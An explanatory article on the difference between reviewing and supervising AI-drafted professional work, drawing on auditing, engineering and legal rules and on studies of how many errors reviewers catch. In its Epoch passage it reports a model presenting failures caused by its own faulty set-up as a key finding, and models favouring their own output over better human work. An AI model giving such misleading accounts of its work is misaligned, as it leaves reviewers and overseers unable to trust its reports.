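# Reviewing and Supervising AI-Generated Professional Work

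## What reviewing and supervising mean

AI-generated professional work is the kind of work trained professionals normally produce, such as a legal summary, an audit memo, a structural calculation or a piece of software, but drafted by an AI system. Most of these systems are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and produce prose and code on request. Increasingly they run as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. A person usually still gives the sign-off, the formal act of approving the work and accepting responsibility for it, but can do so without having checked the work.

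A sign-off can mean that someone reviewed the work or that they supervised it. Review means examining a finished output and deciding whether to accept, correct or reject it. Supervision means continuing responsibility for, and control over, how the work is done: assigning the task, giving instructions, monitoring, intervening and reviewing.

Review is therefore one part of supervision. A person can review without supervising. For example, an outside lawyer may comment on a finished document without having had any say in how it was produced. Supervising without any review makes much less sense, because a supervisor who never looks at an output cannot tell whether the instructions worked. Supervisors don't have to read everything, though. They can examine a sample, or hand the review to a colleague and keep responsibility for the whole. Auditing, engineering and law each define reviewing and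 supervising in their own terms, but in practice the two differ in five ways.

| | Review | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| When the human enters | After the AI system has finished | Before the work starts, and stays until it ends |
| What the human sees | The output, and any sources that come with it | The instructions, the inputs, the intermediate steps and the output |
| What the human can change | The output | The task, the inputs, the instructions, the output, and whether the work continues |
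| What the human must know | What a correct output looks like and where to verify it | The same, plus how the AI system works and where it tends to fail |
| What the human answers for | The decision to accept, correct or reject | That decision, the choice to use AI for the task, and the conduct of the work |

Everyday language blurs the difference between reviewing and supervising. Many organisations speak of a "human in the loop", whom Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes as someone responsible for reviewing AI outputs, with the authority to overturn them. That role is review, but the duties Tate and Yang go on to list include giving feedback to improve the tool's performance. This belongs to supervision, and a person who sees only finished documents is badly placed to do it. On liability, Tate and Yang point out that an AI tool cannot be held accountable, so accountability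 falls on humans, most often the organisation using the tool, and sometimes the developer, the vendor or whoever provided faulty data.

### One wrong date in a contract summary

Suppose a company has a 120-page supply contract that took effect on 1 January 2024. Clause 14 sets a five-year term ending on 31 December 2028, but two years in, the parties signed a three-page amendment that moved the end date to 31 December 2027. The contract renews for three more years unless one of the parties gives notice at least six months before the end date. The company asks an AI system for a two-page summary. The summary wrongly gives the termination date as 31 December 2028, but everything else in it is right.

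The mistake is expensive. The company has to give notice by the end of June 2027, but anyone working from the summary would put June 2028 in the calendar. By then the company would be six months into a renewal it never wanted.

A reviewer who has only the summary can still usefully check that the dates agree with one another, that the sums add up and that no expected heading is missing. These checks would not catch the error, because a five-year period starting in January 2024 does end in December 2028. Reading the same two pages more carefully would, if anything, make the reviewer more confident in the wrong date. A reviewer who remembered the amendment would catch the error. A reviewer who didn't remember it could still refuse to approve any date without seeing the contract, which requires no knowledge of the deal, only the authority to send work back and the willingness to use it.

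A reviewer who has the contract is much better off, but can still miss the error by checking only the clause the summary cites. If the summary cites clause 14, the reviewer turns to it and finds the same date, 31 December 2028. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know that later amendments override the original text and have the amendment in the file. It also helps to look for the end date in the papers before reading the summary. The reviewer then has an independent view, a judgement of what the answer should be that doesn't rely on the AI's output.

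Verifying every statement in the summary would mean reading most of the 123 pages, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A sensible reviewer with an hour checks the few facts that would do the most damage if wrong, such as a termination date.

If the reviewer finds the error and corrects it, the summary is now right, but the reviewer may not know why it went wrong. Perhaps the AI system never received the amendment, in which case every price or delivery term that the amendment changed is suspect too. Perhaps the system had the amendment and ignored it. The summary could look the same either way. If the company is putting 200 supplier contracts through the same process, correcting one summary does nothing for the other 199.

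The supervisor who set the task had several earlier chances:

1. Before any drafting, the supervisor decides what goes in, and can ask the contracts department for every amendment and side letter.
2. The instructions can require the AI system to give, next to each date, the clause it comes from and any later document that changes it.
3. A trial run on an old contract, with an amendment and dates the company already knows, could expose the weakness before it matters.
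4. The supervisor can set a control point, a fixed moment at which the AI system must stop for a human to inspect, authorise or redirect its work. A good place for one is after the system has listed the documents it found and before it writes anything. The list takes a minute to read, and someone who knows the deal will see that the amendment is missing.

The supervisor still has to arrange a check of the finished summary, because an AI system can pick the wrong date even with the right documents and good instructions. But the reviewer now knows which documents and instructions the system had, and the supervisor can change the instructions for the remaining contracts.

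A supervisor can also miss the problem with the same date. A supervisor who does not know that companies amend their contracts will not ask for amendments or notice that they are missing from the list of documents at the control point. Control over the process also helps little if the supervisor has no time to look or cannot stop the run when something seems wrong.

### Subtle errors, bias and complacency

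A subtle error, such as the wrong date, seems plausible, and a reader can catch it only with a source, a calculation or prior knowledge. Naming the wrong company in the summary would be an obvious error, because anyone at the client would spot it on the first line. Subtlety depends partly on the reader, so the lawyer who negotiated the amendment would find "31 December 2028" obviously wrong.

Two habits of mind make such errors more likely to get through. Both terms come from research on aircraft cockpits and other automated systems.

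*Automation bias* is giving an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants. For example, a lawyer sees an end date of 2028 in the AI summary but remembers agreeing to an earlier one. The lawyer shows automation bias by assuming the memory is wrong without checking the signed amendment, which is within reach. Deferring to the summary would be reasonable if the memory were hazy, there were no documents to check and the tool were nearly always right.

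*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability justifies. For example, a lawyer finds no errors in the first thirty AI-generated summaries and skims the rest, although about one in forty has a wrong date. Checking a very reliable system lightly can be a good use of time, so judging whether a reviewer is complacent requires some idea of how often the system is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

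Bias, a fault in weighing evidence, and complacency, a fault in looking for it, can each lead to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the company enters June 2028 in its calendar. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, if an AI tool highlights risky clauses but not one that exposes the company to unlimited liability, a lawyer who reads only the highlighted passages will not see that clause. Omission errors are especially difficult for reviewers because, unlike a false statement on the page, a missing warning gives them nothing to question.

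### How much professional work AI does, and how well

The highest published shares of AI-written work come from software. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline from that figure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*, the company had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering its production codebase in the second quarter. Its leadership estimated the share at over 90% when scripts and experimental code were included. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the production share was in the low single digits.

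Anthropic also said in the filing that its engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing code line by line, so supervision is now a good part of their job.

These numbers need some care because Anthropic builds the tool it is reporting on and wrote the filing for investors. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identified the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that helps build better AI, so a high share of AI-written code is part of the pitch. That is no reason to disbelieve the figure, but the figure is a poor guide to what happens in a law firm or a hospital. It also measures volume. The Decoder noted that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024 and still called the real productivity gain unclear. The filing gives a multiple of over 45 for the third quarter, a jump so steep that the two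 counts may not measure the same thing. Whatever the right multiple, either somebody checks far more code per engineer than before, or the extra code goes unchecked.

The figure is lower for freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete paid online projects from start to finish, in fields including architecture, graphic design, audio and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the 16.1%, while the other two models in the July update managed 6.3% and 8.3%. Progress is fast, but even the best system in July failed on about five projects in six.

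The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to a reviewer's situation, since its staff graded AI work by hand against the standard they apply to one another. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, in five areas ranging from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks had a human submitted it.

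In November, Hong (2026) reported on six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None reached the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. If the graders used the same criteria in both rounds, the best average rose by 17 points in under a month. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that a model may be a poor reviewer of its own drafts.

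Epoch's test is small and comes from a single employer. It may also understate what AI can do, because Epoch had already dropped one task, basic chart-making, after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Since no human could step in, the scores describe the work a reviewer would receive if nobody had supervised it. A draft that meets 65% or even 82% of the criteria doesn't indicate which parts fail.

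One case from the October round shows how hard those parts can be to see. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. This is the same type of subtle error as the termination date. Only someone who looked at the settings, or knew roughly what to expect, would recognise that the finding came from a fault in the set-up.

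Errors like this may be becoming more typical. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called AI capabilities "jagged" because systems that answer expert-level science questions could still fail to count the objects in a picture. By November, Mollick (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest model's unevenness was no longer a matter of simple errors or hallucinations (invented facts stated as true), which made it harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits the Epoch example. If it is right, the mistakes any attentive reader could catch are going away first.

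Tate and Yang estimate that the person who created a document used to do about 80% of the total work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed the proportions. Their evidence is a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, so the percentages are rough. Someone with a language model can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even in a field they don't know, and a subject expert then spends hours repairing it. Supervision is then split between the person who sets the task and controls the tool but lacks the knowledge to judge the result, and the expert who has that knowledge but becomes involved only after the report is written.

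## How auditing, engineering and law separate the two

Before language models existed, auditors, engineers and lawyers wrote rules for supervising work that a professional hands to junior staff. Their regulators are now applying those rules to software. The three professions draw the line between reviewing and supervising in different places, and they disagree on whether a careful check of finished work can ever be enough.

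### Auditing

An audit ends in a formal opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of serious misstatements. A team does most of the work, and one person, the engagement partner, is responsible for the audit and the opinion. Under the UK Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220 (Revised July 2021)* (2021), a partner who assigns work to the team keeps overall responsibility for it by directing, supervising and reviewing it.

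*Direction* starts before the work. Team members learn what they are responsible for, what each piece of work should achieve, and which procedures to carry out, when and how extensively. They also learn that a tight budget does not justify dropping a planned procedure.

*Supervision* happens during the work. The supervisor tracks progress against the plan, checks whether each piece of work has achieved its purpose and makes sure the team still has the resources it needs. If a task proves harder than expected, the supervisor can move it to someone more experienced. The supervisor also coaches staff and makes it safe for them to raise concerns.

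*Review* means examining work already done. The reviewer considers whether the team followed the standards, raised the significant matters and gathered enough suitable evidence to support its conclusions. The reviewer also considers whether the team should do more work, or different work.

Supervision in the broad sense includes all of this. The FRC uses the word more narrowly, for what happens while the team is working.

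The partner must review documents on significant matters and significant judgements, at suitable points during the audit as well as at the end. They do not have to read every document. The depth of review depends on the risk of misstatement, the complexity of the audit and the experience of the person who did the work. The partner must also stay involved throughout. The FRC lists signs that a partner was not involved enough, such as a late review of the audit plan, or staff who never received proper instructions. A partner who ignored the team for months and then carefully read every working paper would therefore still fail the requirement to stay involved.

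Audit firms must also plan the work so that more experienced people direct, supervise and review the work of less experienced ones. This rule is hard to apply to a language model, which may recall more accounting standards than a first-year trainee but have less information about the client than anyone on the team. If a trainee uses a model to draft an analysis that a manager would once have written, and then checks the draft, the trainee is reviewing work above their own level, which the rule is meant to prevent.

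The 2021 standard only partly deals with this. It defines the audit team as the individuals who perform audit procedures, and it treats software as a "technological resource", with a warning against overreliance. The duties of direction, supervision and review therefore apply to the trainee. A more experienced colleague has to make sure the trainee's work is properly reviewed, including whatever the trainee accepted from the AI system, but these paragraphs don't require anyone to supervise the AI system itself.

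The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) deals with the AI system and is aimed at the central teams that develop AI tools inside audit firms. It uses "human in the loop" to mean someone who directs, authorises or reviews what the system does while it is running, which is a wider role than the reviewer of outputs whom Tate and Yang describe.

The FRC then separates review, which is the examination of final outputs, from oversight, which applies to agents and takes place at control points while the system is still working. A control point can come when a certain result is ready, when the agent is about to take a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time. Oversight in this sense is the monitoring and intervening part of supervision.

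Central teams in the firm handle other parts of supervision. They design the workflow, write many of the instructions, train staff and test the tool before release, which the FRC calls certification. In both of the FRC's worked examples, auditors have to use prewritten prompts from a library. In one, an auditor who wants to change a prompt can ask the central team whether that would be appropriate. This has the advantage that specialists can write and test the prompts, but they don't know the client, and the auditors who do can't easily change the prompts.

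The FRC asks that reviewers be competent enough to identify potential faults in the output. General audit and accounting expertise is sometimes enough, though knowing the relevant part of the audit may improve the review, and some tools require a specialist reviewer. Reviewers also need to know how the tool tends to go wrong, so even the FRC's narrower idea of review requires some knowledge of the AI system.

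The FRC also says a review "may involve forming an independent view" to compare with some or all of the output. For example, if the tool has listed the risks of misstatement, the auditor might identify possible risks without relying on the list. If the tool has written a summary, the auditor might read the source and confirm that the key information is right. The wording is permissive, and the FRC doesn't specify whether the auditor should look at the source or the AI's answer first.

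How much review a tool needs depends on what else the firm has done. If a tool has performed consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that a lighter review may be appropriate. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing gives less assurance about the output they will get, and the review may need to be heavier. The FRC's two examples, both about a hypothetical firm, have very different outcomes.

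In the first example, an AI tool summarises the minutes of a client's board meetings. The auditor must still read the minutes, and must examine the cited passages in more detail where the summary conflicts with what the auditor knows of the company or affects the assessment of risk. The firm had considered whether a more complex system might make reading the minutes unnecessary, but it was too unsure that current models could produce good enough summaries consistently. Because the auditor would read the minutes, the firm accepted more errors in testing than it otherwise would have.

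In the second example, a tool reads a company's sales contracts, scores each one for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly, and picks those above a threshold for auditors to test. Nobody checks the individual scores. The auditor considers only whether the overall result fits their understanding of the company, and answers questions the tool refers to a human. The firm relies mainly on testing.

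This trade is reasonable up to a point, since checking every score by hand would remove most of the benefit, and auditors do examine the contracts the tool selects. But if the tool gives a risky contract a low score, the auditor may never open it, which would be an omission error. Auditors are trained to watch for signs of this while they test the other contracts, but those signs may be faint. The referrals to a human are also a weak safeguard, because they depend on the language model flagging its own uncertain results. The FRC warns that such tools can produce wrong answers that sound confident.

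The FRC's web version of the guidance is a small example of unreviewed AI output. The FRC used an AI tool to convert it from a PDF, and a notice at the top of the page warns that no human has verified the conversion. One sentence breaks off in the middle, which any attentive reader can see. The page also omits a sentence from the official PDF that introduces three kinds of input to an AI system. The omission is harmless, but only someone comparing the page with the PDF would notice it.

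### Engineering

In the United States, licensed engineers sign off plans and reports by applying a seal. They may seal only work over which they had responsible charge. The national council of state licensing boards maintains a model law that defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets responsible charge strictly. Its position statement *Responsible Charge* (2017) requires the engineer to be active in the work from beginning to end, and either to make the engineering decisions or to direct and control the people who make them. An engineer who had no part in developing a document and only reviews it once it is finished does not qualify, and the statement makes no exception for a very thorough review. As a professional body's position, it does not bind state boards. It had an expiry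 date of September 2022, but the NSPE's ethics board has since relied on it in a case about AI.

California's regulation puts more weight on what the engineer knows. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge*, an engineer who signs documents must be able to answer questions from other licensed and fully competent engineers about the project's decisions. The questions could cover the design criteria, method of analysis, choice of materials or cost of alternatives. The answers must be detailed enough to leave little doubt about the engineer's technical knowledge. The engineer must show that they "made, or reviewed and approved" the decisions and knew enough about the project to do so, but they do not have to win an argument about them.

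The words "reviewed and approved" leave more room for AI drafts than the NSPE's definition does, but the questions an engineer must be able to answer still make the test demanding. Suppose an AI system chose a pipe material and the engineer confirmed that the drawings were consistent and the pipe was strong enough. If the engineer never considered the alternatives, they could not explain to a colleague why they preferred this material to a cheaper one, even if the choice was good. California also requires independent control and direction of the work, so good answers alone would not be enough.

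The regulation also covers an engineer who takes over a project because the original engineer is no longer available. The successor may assume responsible charge by exercising the necessary control, accepting responsibility for the decisions and passing the same test of questions. This is probably the regulation's closest parallel to adopting an AI-drafted design, and it suggests that an engineer could adopt one by working through its decisions. However, the original engineer generally stays responsible for the earlier work, and that safeguard would be missing with an AI system because it can't be responsible for anything.

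NSPE's Board of Ethical Review decided the AI case, number 24-2, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. It concerns Engineer A, an environmental engineer with several years of experience. A client wanted a report on a contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site that Engineer A had been observing for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure.

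Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and had always relied on a mentor to review drafts. The mentor had just retired. Engineer A used AI software to write a first draft of the report and an unfamiliar AI drafting tool, new to the market, for the design. These tools helped produce the work but did not replace the mentor's review.

Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, searching for copied phrases and changing some of the wording. Engineer A checked the design only quickly and made some changes to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it. The design had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

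The board found that Engineer A was competent and had reviewed the report's text properly, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. It also found that Engineer A had acted unethically by putting the client's private information into the software without permission and by failing to document the necessary technical citations. On the design, the board accepted the use of an AI tool in principle but found that Engineer A had not maintained responsible charge before sealing the documents.

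The board compared the case with its earlier decisions about software. In Case 90-6, some 35 years ago, it let engineers seal documents that they, or people under their direction and control, had prepared with computer-aided design. In Case 98-3, it condemned an engineer who bought a CD-ROM that promised anyone could design a highway by pointing and clicking, and who then offered design services without any experience in the field. The board accepted that Engineer A, unlike the engineer in Case 98-3, was competent, but competence did not help much with a design that Engineer A barely checked.

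The board's approval of the report is hard to reconcile with the strict definition of responsible charge. The board relied on the thorough review, the cross-checking and the edits, all of which took place after the AI software had produced a draft. The NSPE does not accept later checking unless the engineer was also involved in developing the document. Engineer A was involved to a degree, having gathered the client's information, chosen what to enter and refined the prompts. But Engineer A also gathered and entered the information for the design, so early involvement does little to explain why the board judged the report and the design so differently. The thoroughness of the review explains it much better, which means the board came close to treating a good review as a form of control.

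Engineer A's knowledge of the site offers a better way to reconcile the decision with the definition. Engineer A had observed the site for more than a year, and so probably had some idea of what the groundwater data should look like before the software wrote anything. Engineer A would then have had a fair chance of noticing a false trend in the draft. This independent view came from being involved in the work. The board did not make this argument, however. It credited Engineer A's experience as an environmental engineer and mentioned the year at the site only among the facts.

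Knowing the site could not have helped with the parts of the report about how manufacturers make and use the contaminant, where the journal articles mattered more. For the design, local knowledge helped Engineer A adapt the plans to the site, but Engineer A still overlooked the wrong dimensions and missing safety features. To find those errors, Engineer A would have had to measure the drawings and compare them with the regulations.

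The case only weakly supports the idea that a thorough check after the fact is generally enough, because the report and the design differed in the kind of work and the result as well as in how carefully Engineer A checked them. The board noted that the report contained no inaccuracies. If the same careful check against journal articles had missed a serious error, the board might have judged it more harshly.

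For future work, the board set a standard closer to full supervision. It compared using AI to giving a problem to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it. AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

### Law

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that US states adopt with their own changes. Rule 5.1 requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures that give reasonable assurance of ethical conduct. It also requires a lawyer who directly supervises another to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows the rules. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors.

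Under both rules, a supervising lawyer is responsible for someone else's breach only if the lawyer ordered or knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and failed to act. Supervisors can also breach their own duty by not making reasonable efforts to prevent breaches.

In July 2024, the ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Managers must set clear policies on the permitted uses of AI. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff meet their professional duties when they use it, including by training them. Both duties concern the people who use the tool. The opinion covers checking the output mainly under Rule 1.1, on competence, and says that the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

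One example in the opinion closely resembles the case of the company with 200 supplier contracts. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all. The lawyer can first read a smaller set and compare those contracts with their summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer can rely on the tool for the rest. This is the FRC's trade between testing and review on a small scale, and it has the same weakness. If none of the test contracts has an amendment, the tool can pass the test and still give the wrong end date for every contract that has one.

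States have since added their own rules and guidance, many of which restate existing duties. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* says that AI creates no new ethical duties. A comment from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026) lists the rules that a lawyer's use of AI can involve, including Rules 5.1 and 5.3. The Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* reproduces another addition, under which lawyers may be accountable for violations that result from technology they use "directly or indirectly".

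States differ on whom or what the lawyer is supervising. A 2026 Oregon ethics opinion on AI agents that handle client intake applies Rule 5.3 to the company that provides the agent. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the opinion does not treat the agent as an "assistant". The Arkansas Supreme Court has proposed changing the title of its Rule 5.3 from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", as the ABA had already done. Its draft preamble would permit "non-human assistance", including AI, but using it would not excuse a violation.

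A footnote in the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the duty to supervise "technological agents" under competence rather than Rule 5.3. This could matter in a dispute, because under Rule 5.3 a lawyer can argue that an assistant made a mistake despite reasonable supervision. If supervising the agent is part of the lawyer's own competence, the agent's mistake looks more like the lawyer's own.

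Under California's guidance, supervision also requires a lawyer to reasonably understand an AI system's capabilities, data sources and limits before using it, and to reassess them as the system changes. The more autonomy the system has, the more "oversight mechanisms" the lawyer needs, a term the guidance uses for both supervision and review. An agent must not file documents with a court on its own, and the lawyer remains responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice and filings.

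The state is also changing its binding rules, partly because invented citations keep appearing in court filings. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers to verify every authority they cite and to exercise professional judgement over AI inputs and outputs. Managers would have to make reasonable efforts to set up AI policies. A second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026.

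The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* objects that the draft has no language specific to agents. It argues that duties that assume a single output do not fit systems that work through many steps with little human involvement. On a strict reading, lawyers could comply only by giving up most of the time the agent saves. The guidance partly answers this by discussing agents at length, but it doesn't settle whether "all outputs" includes every intermediate step of an agent's work. If every step counts, a lawyer would have to inspect far more than an audit partner, who need not read every working paper the team produces.

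The English courts recently considered how much control a lawyer must keep when delegating to people. The Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), better known as Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys, was about staff who are not authorised to conduct litigation, which means taking the formal steps in a court case, such as issuing a claim. A High Court judge had ruled in 2025 that such staff could support a solicitor but could not conduct litigation themselves, even under supervision, and anyone who did could be committing a crime.

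The Court of Appeal disagreed. In the summary issued with its judgment, it distinguished the tasks of litigation from *carrying on* litigation, which means directing, controlling and taking responsibility for those tasks. An unauthorised employee may perform any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, but the solicitor still carries on the litigation. The solicitor keeps formal responsibility for each step and the professional duties that go with it, such as independence and proper standards of work.

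The court explained only in general terms what supervision requires. A solicitor who delegates work must properly manage, supervise and control it, and regulators are to work out the details. The solicitor will sometimes have to approve steps in advance, but in routine matters it may be enough to hold regular meetings and check a sample of the work.

A solicitor's name on the file is not enough if someone else is really running the case. LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) urged the profession to pay close attention to a caution on this point from Lady Justice Andrews, one of the judges. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* advises firms to keep records showing that authorised people exercise professional responsibility for the key formal steps and strategic decisions.

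Mazur is about people, so it applies to AI only by analogy. Two of the court's methods transfer easily to AI. A lawyer can require approval before an important step, which works like a control point, and can sample an AI system's work just as they would an employee's. Regular meetings are harder to replace, because a junior can admit to being unsure and the solicitor can judge whether the junior has understood the case. A language model can also answer questions about its work, but a fluent answer from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than one from a junior.

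### What the three share and where they differ

In auditing, engineering and law, a qualified person can delegate tasks but remains responsible for the result. How closely that person must supervise depends on the work and on who or what does it. The professions differ most in how early the person must be involved and how much of the output someone must check.

| | Auditing (UK) | Engineering (US) | Law (US and England) |
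|---|---|---|---|
| When must the responsible person be involved? | Throughout the audit | From start to finish for the NSPE; California asks for control and knowledge of the decisions | Through policies, training and supervision; sometimes by approving steps in advance |
| Must someone check every output? | No, testing can replace some of the checking | The engineer must understand and accept the result before sealing it | Yes in California's guidance; ABA Opinion 512 allows testing, and Mazur allows sampling of employees' routine work |
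| How do the rules treat AI? | As a resource in the 2021 standard; the 2026 guidance adds review and oversight of the tool | As a tool whose work needs the same scrutiny as an intern's | Differently from state to state; Mazur did not deal with AI |

Some of the difference comes from what each profession promises. An audit offers reasonable assurance, not certainty, and auditors usually have several sources of evidence for the same figure. The FRC allows a firm to accept a higher risk of faulty AI output if the new procedure would still reduce the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion more than the alternatives would. Engineers have less room for that trade-off, because one missing safety feature can injure someone no matter how good the other drawings are. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, and a low average error rate does not excuse citing an invented case.

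Each profession also assumes that a competent person who checks carefully will find the errors that matter, but none of these rules sets the share of errors that a checker must find.

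## How a reviewer finds errors, and how many are missed

The detection rate is the share of errors in a piece of work that a checker finds. Researchers have measured it for spreadsheets, computer programs, scientific papers, medical notes and AI-drafted messages to patients. Their results range from under 25% to over 90%, depending mostly on what the checker can compare the work with.

### From reading to correcting

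A reviewer corrects an error in six steps, and a failure at any one of them lets the error through. In the earlier supply contract example, the reviewer (1) reads the summary's end date of 31 December 2028; (2) expects a different date, perhaps from memory or from having opened the amendment first; (3) notices that the two don't match; (4) checks the amendment; (5) decides that the summary is wrong and that the mistake matters; and (6) corrects the date.

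Forming an expectation is often the hard part. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who has studied spreadsheet errors for decades, describes the same difficulty in software testing. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), he explains that a tester can feed numbers into a program and look at the result, but needs some way of knowing what the result should have been. Testers call this the oracle problem. With a complex spreadsheet, the tester usually has nothing to compare the result with except the spreadsheet itself. A reviewer who has a two-page summary of a contract, but not the contract, has the same problem.

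A reviewer who knows enough to recognize an error can still read it without noticing anything wrong. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) illustrates this with a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. They feel as sure of their answer as they would of a simple subtraction, although they know enough arithmetic to see that it is wrong. A well-informed reader can miss an error in a plausible sentence of an AI draft in the same way.

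Panko and Ordway (2008) point out in *Sarbanes-Oxley* that overconfident people are likely to stop checking too early. In the contract example, stopping too early would mean opening clause 14 but not the amendment.

A reviewer who finds a mismatch can still explain it away or correct only part of it, for example by changing the end date but not the notice deadline that depends on it. Correcting errors also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing the AI's replies than writing their own. This gives a busy physician a reason to let small faults go, which requires judging correctly which faults are small.

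### What would reveal each kind of fault

The FRC sorts the faults in a language model's output into five categories. Each one calls for a different check.

| Deficiency | What it means | Example in the contract summary | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model made the information up | A penalty for late delivery that appears in no document | Looking for the passage and not finding it |
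| Omission | Something that should be there is missing | No mention that the contract renews automatically | Reading the source, or listing beforehand what the summary should contain |
| Distortion | The meaning, emphasis or implications are wrong | "May end the contract after a late payment", where the contract requires three late payments | Comparing the wording with the full passage |
| Faulty reasoning | The conclusion does not follow | The right end date and notice period, but a deadline three months too late | Redoing the calculation or argument |
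| Inconsistency | Parts of the output conflict, or it departs from earlier outputs for no reason | An end date of 2027 on one page and 2028 on the next | Comparing the parts with one another and with earlier versions |

A reviewer who has only the output can find a contradiction within it, and can sometimes find faulty reasoning. Finding the other three kinds of error usually requires a source or prior knowledge. A hallucination is fairly easy to confirm once the reviewer doubts it, because the reviewer only has to check whether the passage exists. A distortion takes longer, since the passage exists and says something similar. A reviewer can check every fact against the sources perfectly and still miss faulty reasoning, because the facts in the argument may all be right.

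The categories also overlap. If the AI system never received the amendment, that omission from the input makes a statement in the output false, even though the summary reports clause 14 accurately.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find because there is no incorrect text to notice. The reviewer has to know what belongs in the document and notice that it isn't there, so they can easily make an omission error by missing the gap.

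Reviewers overlooked omissions in spreadsheets long before they had AI drafts to check. According to Panko's 2016 overview, inspectors rarely find omissions, especially when the person who built the spreadsheet had misunderstood the situation. If that person forgot one of ten cost items, an error-scanning program doesn't help, because there is no row for it to examine.

More recently, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed studies of AI tools that listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes. They found that most of the errors were omissions. Omissions were reported in 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript, and hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the note. The hallucinations were more often serious, since 44% of them could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

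Multiplying those figures gives about 0.6 potentially harmful errors of each kind per 100 sentences. But invented statements are counted per sentence of the note, and omissions per sentence of the transcript, which is usually longer, so harmful omissions are probably more numerous. A clinician who looks only for invented statements would therefore miss a large share of the potentially harmful errors. In direct comparisons, though, clinicians were more likely than the AI tools to leave information out.

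### The arithmetic of what gets through

The residual error rate is the share of outputs that still contain an error after checking. It depends on two quantities:

**residual error rate = p(1 − d)**

Here *p* is the error prevalence, the share of outputs that contain an error before review, and *d* is the detection rate. The formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every error found and introduces no new ones.

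Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, 8% of them contain an error, and the reviewer's detection rate is 35%. The reviewer catches 28 of the 80 faulty drafts and passes on 52, so the residual error rate is 5.2%. To bring it down to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch 70, a detection rate of 87.5%.

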